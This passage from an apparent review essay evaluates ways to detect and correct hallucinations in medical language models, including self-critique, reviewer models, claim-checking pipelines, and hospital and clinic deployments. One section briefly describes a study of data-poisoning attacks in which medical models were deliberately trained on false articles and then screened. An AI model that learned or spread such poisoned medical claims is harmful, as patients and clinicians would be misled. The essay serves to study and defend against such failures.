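The corrected gains don't follow from the uncorrected scores. GPT-4o accepted 95.4% of right answers and 15.4% of wrong ones, so the correction subtracts 15.4 from a score and divides the result by 0.8. This should make every difference a quarter larger. Qwen2.5's gain of 3.9 points should become 4.9, not the reported 1.2, and BioMistral's loss should remain a loss. The corrected column shows each model's "best" result, so it may come from other runs. The 15.4% is also rough, since it comes from two mistakes on 13 wrong answers.

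Four of the five models improved on both measures, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers don't report how often the review changed a right answer to a wrong one. BioMistral's uncorrected loss of 3 points equals about 29 of the 962 questions, so its review must have changed at least that many right answers to wrong ones, despite the final comparison. BioMistral often failed to follow the instruction to find an error and wrote unrelated medical text instead. Long discharge notes also filled most of the 4,000 or so tokens it can process at once.

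Simpler prompts did not work well. Showing a model examples from similar patients, whether good answers, corrected mistakes or both, made little difference or lowered accuracy. Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed results. Asking for evidence first cut Llama's accuracy from 89.1% to 86.5%, while asking for the conclusion first raised Qwen3's to 94.3%, slightly above its self-critique score. The full self-critique process took about three times as long as a single answer, for example 17 seconds instead of 5 for Qwen2.5.

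These results don't isolate the effect of the critique, because the second attempt also came with an example and a request for a short answer. Still, the task suits a second look, because a model can find a line it overlooked in a discharge summary by rereading, whereas rereading an exam question doesn't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

### Spotting false answers from memory

A model has to detect an error before it can correct it. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested detection separately. The researchers took 10,000 questions with known answers from a set based on PubMed abstracts and had Qwen2.5 14B write a plausible false answer to each. Three smaller models then tried to tell the false answer from the true one. The researchers labelled a false answer "hard" if it fooled all three.

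They then asked 14 models whether individual answers were hallucinated, first without reference material and then with the passage containing the correct information. The table gives the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged answers that were actually hallucinated.

| Model | From memory, all | From memory, hard | With the passage, all | With the passage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
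| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Med42 8B (medical) | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If half of the answers are false, a program that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.67. Only GPT-4o beat that from memory. Its scores imply that it caught about 75% of the false answers and flagged about 29% of the true ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were false, it would flag about 336, and only 75 of those would be false. By the same calculation, with the passage it would catch 87% of the false answers and flag 12% of the true ones.

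When the models were given a "not sure" option, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.80, but it gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers. GPT-4o mini hardly used the option and gave a definite verdict on 98%.

The test may make some models look worse than they are. Pandit and colleagues kept hallucinated answers that fooled GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 7B, and then tested the same three models. This may be why Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B had lower F1 scores than the smaller Gemma and Qwen models. About three-quarters of the "hallucinations" are misreadings of the question, and some of these are true statements. One example answers a question about vitamin C and survival in sepsis by stating that the vitamin is water-soluble, so a model that looks only for false statements would not flag it.

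*CareGuardAI* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 for a model that rated hallucination risk from 1 to 5 on 200 MedHallu samples. The model reliably caught invented mechanisms but was weaker on subtle errors that fitted their context. Errors that models make spontaneously are also hard to detect. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), which was not limited to medicine, the best of six models had an F1 of 0.64.

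### Models compared with doctors and lay readers

*MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues), a separate benchmark with a similar name, used 2,077 health questions, many of them from the public. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, with instructions to put a specific type of hallucination into about three-quarters of them. LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then judged the answers. Thirty people with medical training and 30 without judged a sample of 500. Each score below is the average of the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones.

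| Source of the questions | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with an expert's reasons | Lay readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on a health website | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Letters to the US National Library of Medicine | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Consumer questions about medicines | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 did about as well as lay readers on the medicine questions, worse on the website questions and better on the letters. GPT-3.5, which had written the false answers, scored almost the same as GPT-4, so using a different model as the reviewer barely helped here.

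The experts could consult references such as UpToDate and the NHS website, while the models had none, so part of the experts' lead probably comes from looking things up. GPT-4 improved when given an expert's reasons, although these may have revealed the verdict.

The answer labels may also be unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the labels. That would require the experts to match the labels more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy was only 59% to 81%. All three models are several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models of December 2026 can detect.

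### A reviewer from another developer

How much a different model helps depends partly on how many errors it shares with the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same architecture, or are individually accurate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options.

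This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that the repeated errors of two models overlapped by only 9.6%. The format of the questions may explain much of the difference. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so two models that both get it wrong are more likely to match by chance than two models that answer in their own words and each invent a dose.

More capable models may be less independent reviewers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that false agreement also depends on how often each reviewer is wrong. An accurate reviewer that shares some of the first model's errors can therefore be more useful than a weak one that makes different errors.

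Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models from four families unanimously gave the wrong answer to 6 of 198 hard science questions. The researchers judged four of these to be real shared errors and traced each to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had applied. Verifiers can also wrongly reject the same claims, as two did with 113 claims in the audit of answers about European cardiology guidelines.

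### Letting the reviewers confer

Some systems have several models discuss a question. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one round of discussion. Three copies of a model played different specialists, analysed a question separately and voted. Each then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. The study used Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,272 US exam questions and 2,000 Vietnamese ones.

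On the US questions, discussion raised the share of unanimous votes from 56–90% to 84–97%, depending on the model. But the final answers were hardly more accurate than a majority vote taken before the discussion, and sometimes less accurate. Voting on five independent answers was more accurate still, by 0.9 to 4.4 points, and used fewer tokens.

Across both question sets, specialists who disagreed with the other two adopted the majority's answer in 59% to 72% of cases when their own was right, and in 63% to 78% when it was wrong. As a result, agreement after the discussion was almost useless for finding errors. On the US questions, its AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.67 to 0.69 for agreement in the first votes. Unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time if the first vote had also been unanimous, but only 58% to 63% if it had been split two to one.

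Using three different models didn't prevent this loss on the Vietnamese questions, even though their initial answers varied more. Before the discussion, they were unanimous on 40% of the questions, compared with 72% for three copies of Qwen3-32B. A developer can keep the useful signal by recording the first votes and stopping when they are unanimous. On both question sets, stopping early came within 0.4 points of the full system's accuracy and used an average of 4.5 to 7 model calls instead of nine.

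### Looking again with new evidence

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied the errors that repeated sampling can't catch. Qwen3-8B answered 746 US exam questions the same way in all eight attempts, and 100 of those answers were wrong. They then tried several ways of making the model reconsider, and counted an answer as overturned if the majority of eight new attempts no longer supported it.

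When told to play devil's advocate, the model changed none of the 746 answers. Adding irrelevant documents led it to change 1% of the wrong ones. The researchers then had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer, and added the retrieved passages to the prompt. Even with a neutral instruction, the model then changed 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones.

The new evidence clearly made the difference, but letting the model replace its answers on this basis would be risky. Right answers were much more common than wrong ones, so those percentages amount to about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones overturned. A system that accepted every change would have become less accurate. A changed answer is more useful as a warning, since about a third of the overturned answers had been wrong, compared with 13% of all the unanimous ones.

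## Can software check each claim against records and trusted sources?

Claim-by-claim checking compares each statement in an answer with a patient's record or a trusted source. One such system agreed with a panel of clinicians on about 93% of sentences in model-written hospital summaries. The method is less dependable at finding the few wrong claims. A single run of a similar pipeline on GPT-5.4's answers about cardiology guidelines caught only 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, and about half of the claims it flagged were not hallucinations.

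### From a paragraph to a list of verdicts

Most systems follow five steps:

1. Split: a language model rewrites the answer as short statements that each make one claim and can be understood alone.
2. Search: the software retrieves the passages most relevant to each claim. The query is a finished claim, so it is usually more specific than the user's original question.
3. Compare: a model judge runs an entailment check. If the passages are true, must the claim be true, must it be false, or could it be either?
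4. Label: the judge marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
5. Act: the software keeps the claim, removes it, rewrites it or flags it for a person.

Suppose a discharge summary includes this sentence: "The patient received intravenous ceftriaxone for pneumonia, takes apixaban 5 mg once a day and stopped smoking in 2019." A model drafted the summary, and a doctor added the detail about smoking after talking to the patient.

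| Claim | Evidence in the record | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient received intravenous ceftriaxone for pneumonia | The drug chart lists three days of it, and a ward note gives the diagnosis | Supported | Keep |
| The patient takes apixaban 5 mg once a day | The medication list has 5 mg twice a day | Contradicted | Flag, and suggest "twice a day" |
| The patient stopped smoking in 2019 | No note mentions smoking | Not addressed | Ask the doctor to confirm |

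The second claim gives half the listed dose of a blood thinner, so catching it could prevent a clot. Software could automatically rewrite the claim to match the medication list, but the list might be out of date if a doctor changed the dose that morning.

The third claim is true, but nobody wrote it down, so software that removed everything the record doesn't support would delete it. The software would also give the same label to a date the model had invented, so someone who knows the patient has to decide whether each unsupported claim is true.

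### Hospital summaries and the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this approach. It used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of notes written at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, mostly in intensive care. For each patient, the system checked two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B. The same model split the accounts and the records into statements, then judged each statement in an account against up to 50 from the patient's record.

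Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The table shows the results for the model-written accounts.

| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' consensus | Agreement between two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The paper's headline comparison is between VeriFact's result on sentences (92.7%) and the clinicians' result on single claims (88.5%). HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the final journal version and also compares it with 88.5%.

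As with SourceCheckup, using a consensus also favours the software. If clinicians made independent mistakes at the same rate on every claim, two who agreed on 88.5% of claims would each match the correct label about 94% of the time. If they disagreed only on a few ambiguous claims, the figure would be closer to 88.5%. VeriFact's result on single claims is at the bottom of this 88.5% to 94% range for a typical clinician. On sentences, the same calculation gives a range of about 85% to 92%, and VeriFact does at least as well as a clinician.

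Most statements in the model-written accounts were supported, and these were easier to judge. Among statements that at least one clinician labelled "supported", two clinicians agreed 66% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of text. Among those that at least one labelled "not supported", they agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. The clinicians' labels, used as the "ground truth", are therefore least reliable for unsupported statements, which a checker most needs to catch.

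VeriFact caught some subtle errors. One account said a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, the reason was a procedure.

VeriFact was poor at distinguishing between its two negative labels. "Not supported" is for claims that the record contradicts or only partly backs, and "not addressed" is for claims it doesn't mention. It labelled one patient's history of heart muscle disease "not supported" because the retrieved facts didn't mention it, which is the definition of "not addressed". One of VeriFact's best configurations never used "not addressed" for a model-written sentence. In the discharge example, it would probably have given the smoking claim and the wrong apixaban dose the same label, although they call for different responses.

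Agreement was lower on the clinicians' own accounts, which drew on conversations and notes missing from the database. Even with the two negative labels merged, VeriFact matched the consensus on only 79.2% of single claims. Chung and colleagues expect a similar decline when a doctor edits a model's draft, since the doctor may add unrecorded facts.

Retrieving more facts improved the results more than changing any other setting, and the improvement had not levelled off at 50 facts, the most the team's hardware allowed. Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the latest admission. The dataset's updated release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), includes labels from newer judge models, such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

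### When the software rewrites the answer

VeriFact outputs only a label and an explanation. The pipeline in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* also corrected the answers. GPT-5.4 first answered 160 questions without retrieved text. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim about a guideline against five retrieved passages, and the pipeline rewrote the refuted claims and checked them again. The prompt told GPT-5.4 not to hedge, because the check can miss errors that are worded vaguely.

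The researchers ran the pipeline three times with each of four search methods. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the hallucinations, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. These percentages appear to be shares of the 59 distinct hallucinations the project found, so they exclude any that every run missed. Repeating the check is cheap, since the project spent $51.82 on 1,920 checked answers, or less than 3 cents each, but every extra run can add false flags. A second model judge agreed with the first on only 74% of the decisions it reviewed.

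Rewriting repaired many errors but introduced others. The final answers still contained 76 claims that the checker refuted. Of these, 27 were correct, and 17 of the other 49 were errors introduced by the rewriting. Wrongly flagging a correct claim does more damage in a system that rewrites automatically, because the rewrite can make the claim wrong.

The pipeline reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but that figure seems to leave out errors that the checker accepted. An internist who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts put the error rate among them at 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). If errors were independent, an answer with ten such claims would have a 28% chance of containing at least one error.

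### CHECK and the fall from 31% to 0.3%

A system called CHECK seems to have had a much larger effect. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) reports that CHECK reduced Llama 3.3 70B's hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3% when the model was asked 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials.

A model judge compared each answer with a database of trial summaries and checked separately whether the database supported the answer and whether it contradicted it. An answer that was only supported counted as a fact, and one that was only contradicted counted as a hallucination. If neither applied, the database had a coverage gap. If both applied, either the judge had made an error or the database contained one.

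| What Llama received with the question | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Raw registry record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Curated summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The rate fell to 0.3% because the prompt included a summary of the trial instead of only its title, not because false answers were found and corrected. This amounts to retrieval with a search that never fails. The raw record is a fairer baseline, and including it had already reduced the rate to 3.6%.

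Llama 3.3 70B also wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers. If it had misreported a trial's result in a summary, an answer that repeated the mistake would have counted as a fact. People checked a sample of the summaries and verdicts, which reduces but doesn't remove this risk.

CHECK's second part is a classifier that needs no database. It runs the finished answer through five models and records the probability each one assigns to every token. Low, evenly spread probabilities suggest that the models lack the information to answer. If one model gives a statement a high probability and the others don't, that model has probably hallucinated it.

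The classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 on the trial answers and 0.96 on a separate set of statements about diseases. Both tests were probably easier than the task would be in a hospital. Among the trial answers, most false examples were based on a title and most true ones on a summary, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise uninformed answers. The false statements about diseases were artificial, not a model's own mistakes.

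The database and the classifier can make up for each other's weaknesses. If the database contradicts an answer that the classifier accepts, all five models may have learned the same falsehood, which repeated sampling would also miss. CHECK sends such conflicts to a person. If the database lacks the relevant information, the classifier gives a provisional verdict. Reviewers checked 20 of these verdicts and disagreed with one, but they had picked the ten answers with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest, so the doubtful cases in the middle remain untested.

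Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues also used the classifier to decide which exam questions GPT-4o should attempt 12 times. The extra attempts on the riskiest 40% of questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 5 points, but about 3 of those came from chain-of-thought prompting alone.

### Matching claims to a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes". *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) used a knowledge graph to screen text from small models that the researchers had deliberately trained on false medical articles. GPT-4 extracted triplets from each passage, and an embedding model looked for matches among the graph's 416,302 triplets. The method treated a triplet without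 a match as a sign of possible harm.

The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives its precision (the share of flags that were correct) as 81.3%, although the other two figures imply 80.3%.

That precision would be lower for a model that rarely writes anything harmful. If half of the test passages were harmful, the figures imply that the filter flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if only 5% of passages were harmful, fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

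The filter can recognise only relations that the graph contains. The team first considered UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, but it captured only about 11% of true relations. For example, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The team chose BIOS instead, a graph built by software that extracted facts from PubMed articles. This gave it broader coverage but meant it could contain extraction errors.

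Simple triplets also leave out doses and conditions. "Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis" matches the graph whether the passage recommends taking the drug weekly or, dangerously, every day.

### Compulsory web search

A system can also check claims on the open web, which covers more than any curated database. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) reports results from MedROAD V2, an earlier version of Boulanger's hospital record system, which has an assistant that runs on Claude. When web-search verification was mandatory, the assistant's hallucination rate fell from roughly 10% to 3%, but answers took three to five times as long. These figures are second-hand, from a paper on the system's successor, so they are weaker evidence than the cardiology audit.

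If they are right, the check prevents about 7 bad answers in 100. An answer that now takes 5 seconds would take 15 to 25, which is acceptable for a discharge letter but slow for an urgent question at the bedside. Making the search compulsory probably matters, because a model that searches only when its confidence is low would skip the check on its confident errors. Even with a compulsory search, the result depends on the pages the search finds, and models with search often misrepresent the pages they cite.

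In the newer version, MedROAD V3, other software calculates a patient's risk of deterioration, and the model now only puts the score and its causes into words. A filter checks the text against the underlying data and replaces it with a fixed template if it fails. Boulanger has not yet tested the quality of these texts with clinicians.

### Claims that split badly

A judge can only assess the claims it receives, so it matters how the text is split. When Chung and colleagues split clinicians' accounts into sentences, 19.8% of the pieces were fragments, instructions, questions or statements too vague to be true or false. When a model rewrote the text as single claims, the share fell to 0.4%.

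Rewriting sentences as claims introduces new errors. One summary listed a chest X-ray, a heart ultrasound and other tests, then said they had shown no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye. The original sentence was reasonable, but the claim is nonsense because a heart ultrasound can't detect such an infection.

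Splitting an answer into claims can also remove a condition. If "Restart warfarin once the wound has healed" becomes "Restart warfarin", the judge may reject correct advice or approve a version that would be dangerous before the wound heals. Keeping whole sentences avoids this, but a sentence may contain one true claim and one false one, and a single label can't be accurate for both.

### Negation, dates and errors in the record

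"Aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke" and "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" share almost all their words, so their embeddings are similar. Alber and colleagues found early on that their search tended to match negative statements to positive ones in the graph, which meant the filter could accept a statement that denied a true fact. They added a step to detect negation.

Dates cause a similar problem. VeriFact gave its judge the date of every fact, but listing the facts by date worked no better than listing them by relevance, so the judge may have made little use of the dates. Such a judge could accept the claim "takes warfarin" based on an old prescription.

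Fixed rules can handle some of these cases better than a model judge. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that converts each statement into an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, then applies numerical, temporal and logical tests. For the apixaban claim, it would compare "once a day" with the frequency in the record. The result is the same on every run, and a hospital can inspect the rule behind it. But the rules cover rare and specialised fields poorly and depend on accurate extraction.

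None of these methods can correct an error in the reference. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including misdiagnoses and outdated text that staff copied from earlier notes. Even after a doctor corrects a diagnosis, the old notes remain, and the search can still retrieve them. When a new patient has few records, VeriFact labels many true statements "not addressed". Like chain-of-verification, it can't detect omissions.

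### Several papers from one trial

If staff copy a wrong diagnosis into five notes, the model judge is given five passages that agree but come from one source. Published research can mislead a judge in the same way, because a single clinical trial often leads to several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges count such papers as independent support.

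One test used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The researchers first gave the judge the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then added either a later analysis of the same trial or the report of an independent trial, ARISE.

When asked to pick the independent study, GPT-5.5 was right in all ten attempts on each of three such claims. But when asked in separate runs to combine the evidence, it counted the later paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts on each claim. It handled word-for-word repeats correctly, so the failure was specific to new papers based on old data.

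The label "supported" may still be right in these cases, but the evidence looks stronger than it is. This matters most when a system requires two independent sources or weighs supporting papers against opposing ones. In such a weighing, two papers from one trial could outweigh a single paper from another.

GPT-5.5 did better when instructed to group papers by trial. On two further claims, it made the error in four of five attempts without the instruction and in none with it, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. The numbers are small and the claims were hand-picked. Repeated attempts on the same claim measure how consistently a model behaves, so they don't show how common the error is across medicine.

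Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error in all five attempts on both claims even with the instruction. Instead of relying on the instruction, a developer who uses a small model as the judge could have ordinary software group the papers by trial registration number and give the model one combined entry per trial. A person would still need to trace papers that don't give a number.

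## Do these methods hold up in clinical use?

Most of the tests used exam questions or stored records, so nobody had to act on a warning. In a clinic, a check helps only if busy people read its warnings and act on them. In a randomized trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, a live check on clinicians' notes improved the notes but did not significantly reduce treatment failures. Hospitals that have published error rates for their record assistants mostly used software checks to count errors afterwards, without warning the clinicians who read the summaries.

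### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 answers when 5% or 30% of them are wrong.

| | 5% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 of 50 | 240 of 300 |
| Right answers flagged | 190 of 950 | 140 of 700 |
| Total flags | 230 | 380 |
| Share of flags that point to an error | 17% | 63% |
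| Errors missed | 10 | 60 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 1.3% | 9.7% |

If a clinician needs two minutes to check each flag, the 230 flags take 7 hours and 40 minutes, or 11.5 minutes per error found. The 380 flags take longer in total but only about 3 minutes per error found.

With the better model, five out of six flags are false, and clinicians who notice this will start to dismiss them. If they dismiss half of the flags unread, the check will catch only 40% of errors instead of 80%. With the worse model, most flags are right, but the absence of a flag is misleading because almost one in ten unflagged answers is wrong.

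A developer can choose a stricter cutoff to reduce the number of flags. If the check then caught 60% of wrong answers and flagged 4% of right ones, the better model would raise 68 flags, 30 of them for wrong answers. The check would miss 20 errors instead of 10. Whether the stricter cutoff is better depends on how harmful the ten additional missed errors are.

### What hospitals have measured

IP Insights, a tool from the patient-records software company Epic, summarises a patient's notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who evaluated the tool in a seven-hospital health system. They split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content, and their AI detector flagged 11.79% of the units as hallucinations. On average, each summary had about 60 units, of which about 7 were flagged.

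The 12% is a share of statements, and it depends on the detector's accuracy. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units from only five summaries. If all nine disagreements were false flags, and the same pattern held in the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9%. If all nine were missed errors, it would be about 15%. The detector was built to measure accuracy, so this result doesn't show whether clinicians would make good use of its flags.

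The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Long records contain repetition, so a summary can skip some notes, but using so few leaves a lot of room for omissions. When the tool summarised a case twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Yesil Science treats this as a sign of distrust, but even that much trust is risky because the summaries contain an average of seven flagged statements.

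Stanford's hospitals built a record assistant, ChatEHR, which puts a patient's record into the prompt and answers questions about it. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) applied a check adapted from VeriFact to 719 summaries from ChatEHR's first three months of general use. They found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 were missing from the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had no more than one. The average is about a third of the Epic tool's, but the summaries may differ in length, and each team used its own detector.

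At Stanford, too, the check ran on stored conversations and gave users no warnings. Users watched a training video that told them to verify the output, and they could rate each response. Only about 5% of users gave ratings, and two-thirds of the ratings were positive. A hospital relying on such ratings would learn little about its error rate.

Shah and colleagues estimate that the assistant could save $2.2 million of clinicians' time a year, but they assume each query saves ten minutes. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, warns that time spent on verification can offset such savings.

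ChatEHR's errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers, who did what, and the overall plan of care. Timing was also the main problem at a 290-bed hospital in Japan that used AI to draft rehabilitation discharge summaries. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations. Twelve were contextual errors, typically old measurements presented as current, and six were fabrications. Five of each type were major. Claim-by-claim checks can miss outdated values because they do appear in the record.

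Error rates are harder to find for AI scribes, which draft a visit note from the conversation between clinician and patient. Idem Labs, which sells audits of hospital AI and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says that record-software vendors have not published hallucination rates for their scribe features. Checking these notes would also require the recording or a transcript, because the medical record does not yet contain what the patient has just said.

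### Do clinicians notice the errors?

Stanford also tested a tool that drafts an account of the hospital stay for the discharge summary. TechTarget describes a ten-week pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote drafts every night, which were emailed to 11 physicians to use or ignore. Stanford University (2026) reports rare errors, less burnout and modest time savings. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, feedback included some reports of omissions and inaccuracies but few of hallucinations. The pilot tested the whole workflow, and the error reports leave out any errors the physicians missed.

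Physicians may miss many errors when they edit AI drafts. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar tool at NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* summarises the results for 100 general medicine admissions. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, but attending physicians later found more inaccuracies in the notes that had started as AI drafts. Automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output, would explain this. Judging a tool by how little clinicians edit its drafts could therefore make it look better than it is.

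Clinicians also ignore good advice. In 2024 Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, added a button to its record system that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o for comments. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. The comments contained hallucinations in 3.4% of visits and harmful advice in 7.8%. In one case, GPT-4o read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

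Clinicians at least partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%), but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance, but the gap may reflect reluctance to change a plan more than a preference for bad advice. In the researchers' audit, most of the 37 cases they had classed as major turned out to be omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by changing nothing, whereas acting on good advice usually means rewriting the plan. In 362 visits, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful guidance.

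The tone of an answer may affect how carefully people check it. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* describes an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which people using a polite or hedging chatbot were modestly better at spotting hallucinations than people using a neutral one.

There is less evidence on whether citations change what clinicians do. Gao's team ran a randomized crossover trial at Duke University with 20 participants and 200 cases. It tested Scout, a record assistant that links each claim to its source. Every Scout response included the links, so the trial can't show how much they contributed.

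### A live check on clinicians' decisions

Penda then redesigned its tool to run automatically while clinicians wrote their notes. The designers wanted it to step in at key decisions without causing alert fatigue, in which clinicians ignore warnings because there are too many. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the result as a traffic light. Green means no action, yellow gives advice, and red requires the clinician to review the comment before continuing.

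*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this version, in which 52 of 103 clinical officers received it and the rest used the same record system without it. Unlike the hospital evaluations, this trial tested the check itself. But GPT-4o checked the clinicians' work rather than another model's answers, so the trial is only indirect evidence about hallucination checks.

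Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the group with the check and 2.0% of those in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the check, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients were in the group without the check.

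The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Independent review linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The check improved the notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found no difference in correct antibiotic use, but the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the check. Better decisions may not show up in a two-week failure rate of 2%, since most patients in primary care recover either way. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the check took clinicians little extra time.

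The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel found no justification for the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice.

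Bad advice therefore can't explain most of the resistance. Fewer false alarms would probably help a checker like the one in the table, but clinicians may still only partly address good warnings. Developers need to measure both whether a flag was right and what changes after it.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

No check on stated claims can catch what an answer leaves out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how much these omissions matter. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and added ten variants of each. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated every action from 1 (severely harmful to do) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

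The main comparison covered 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Following their recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four search tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

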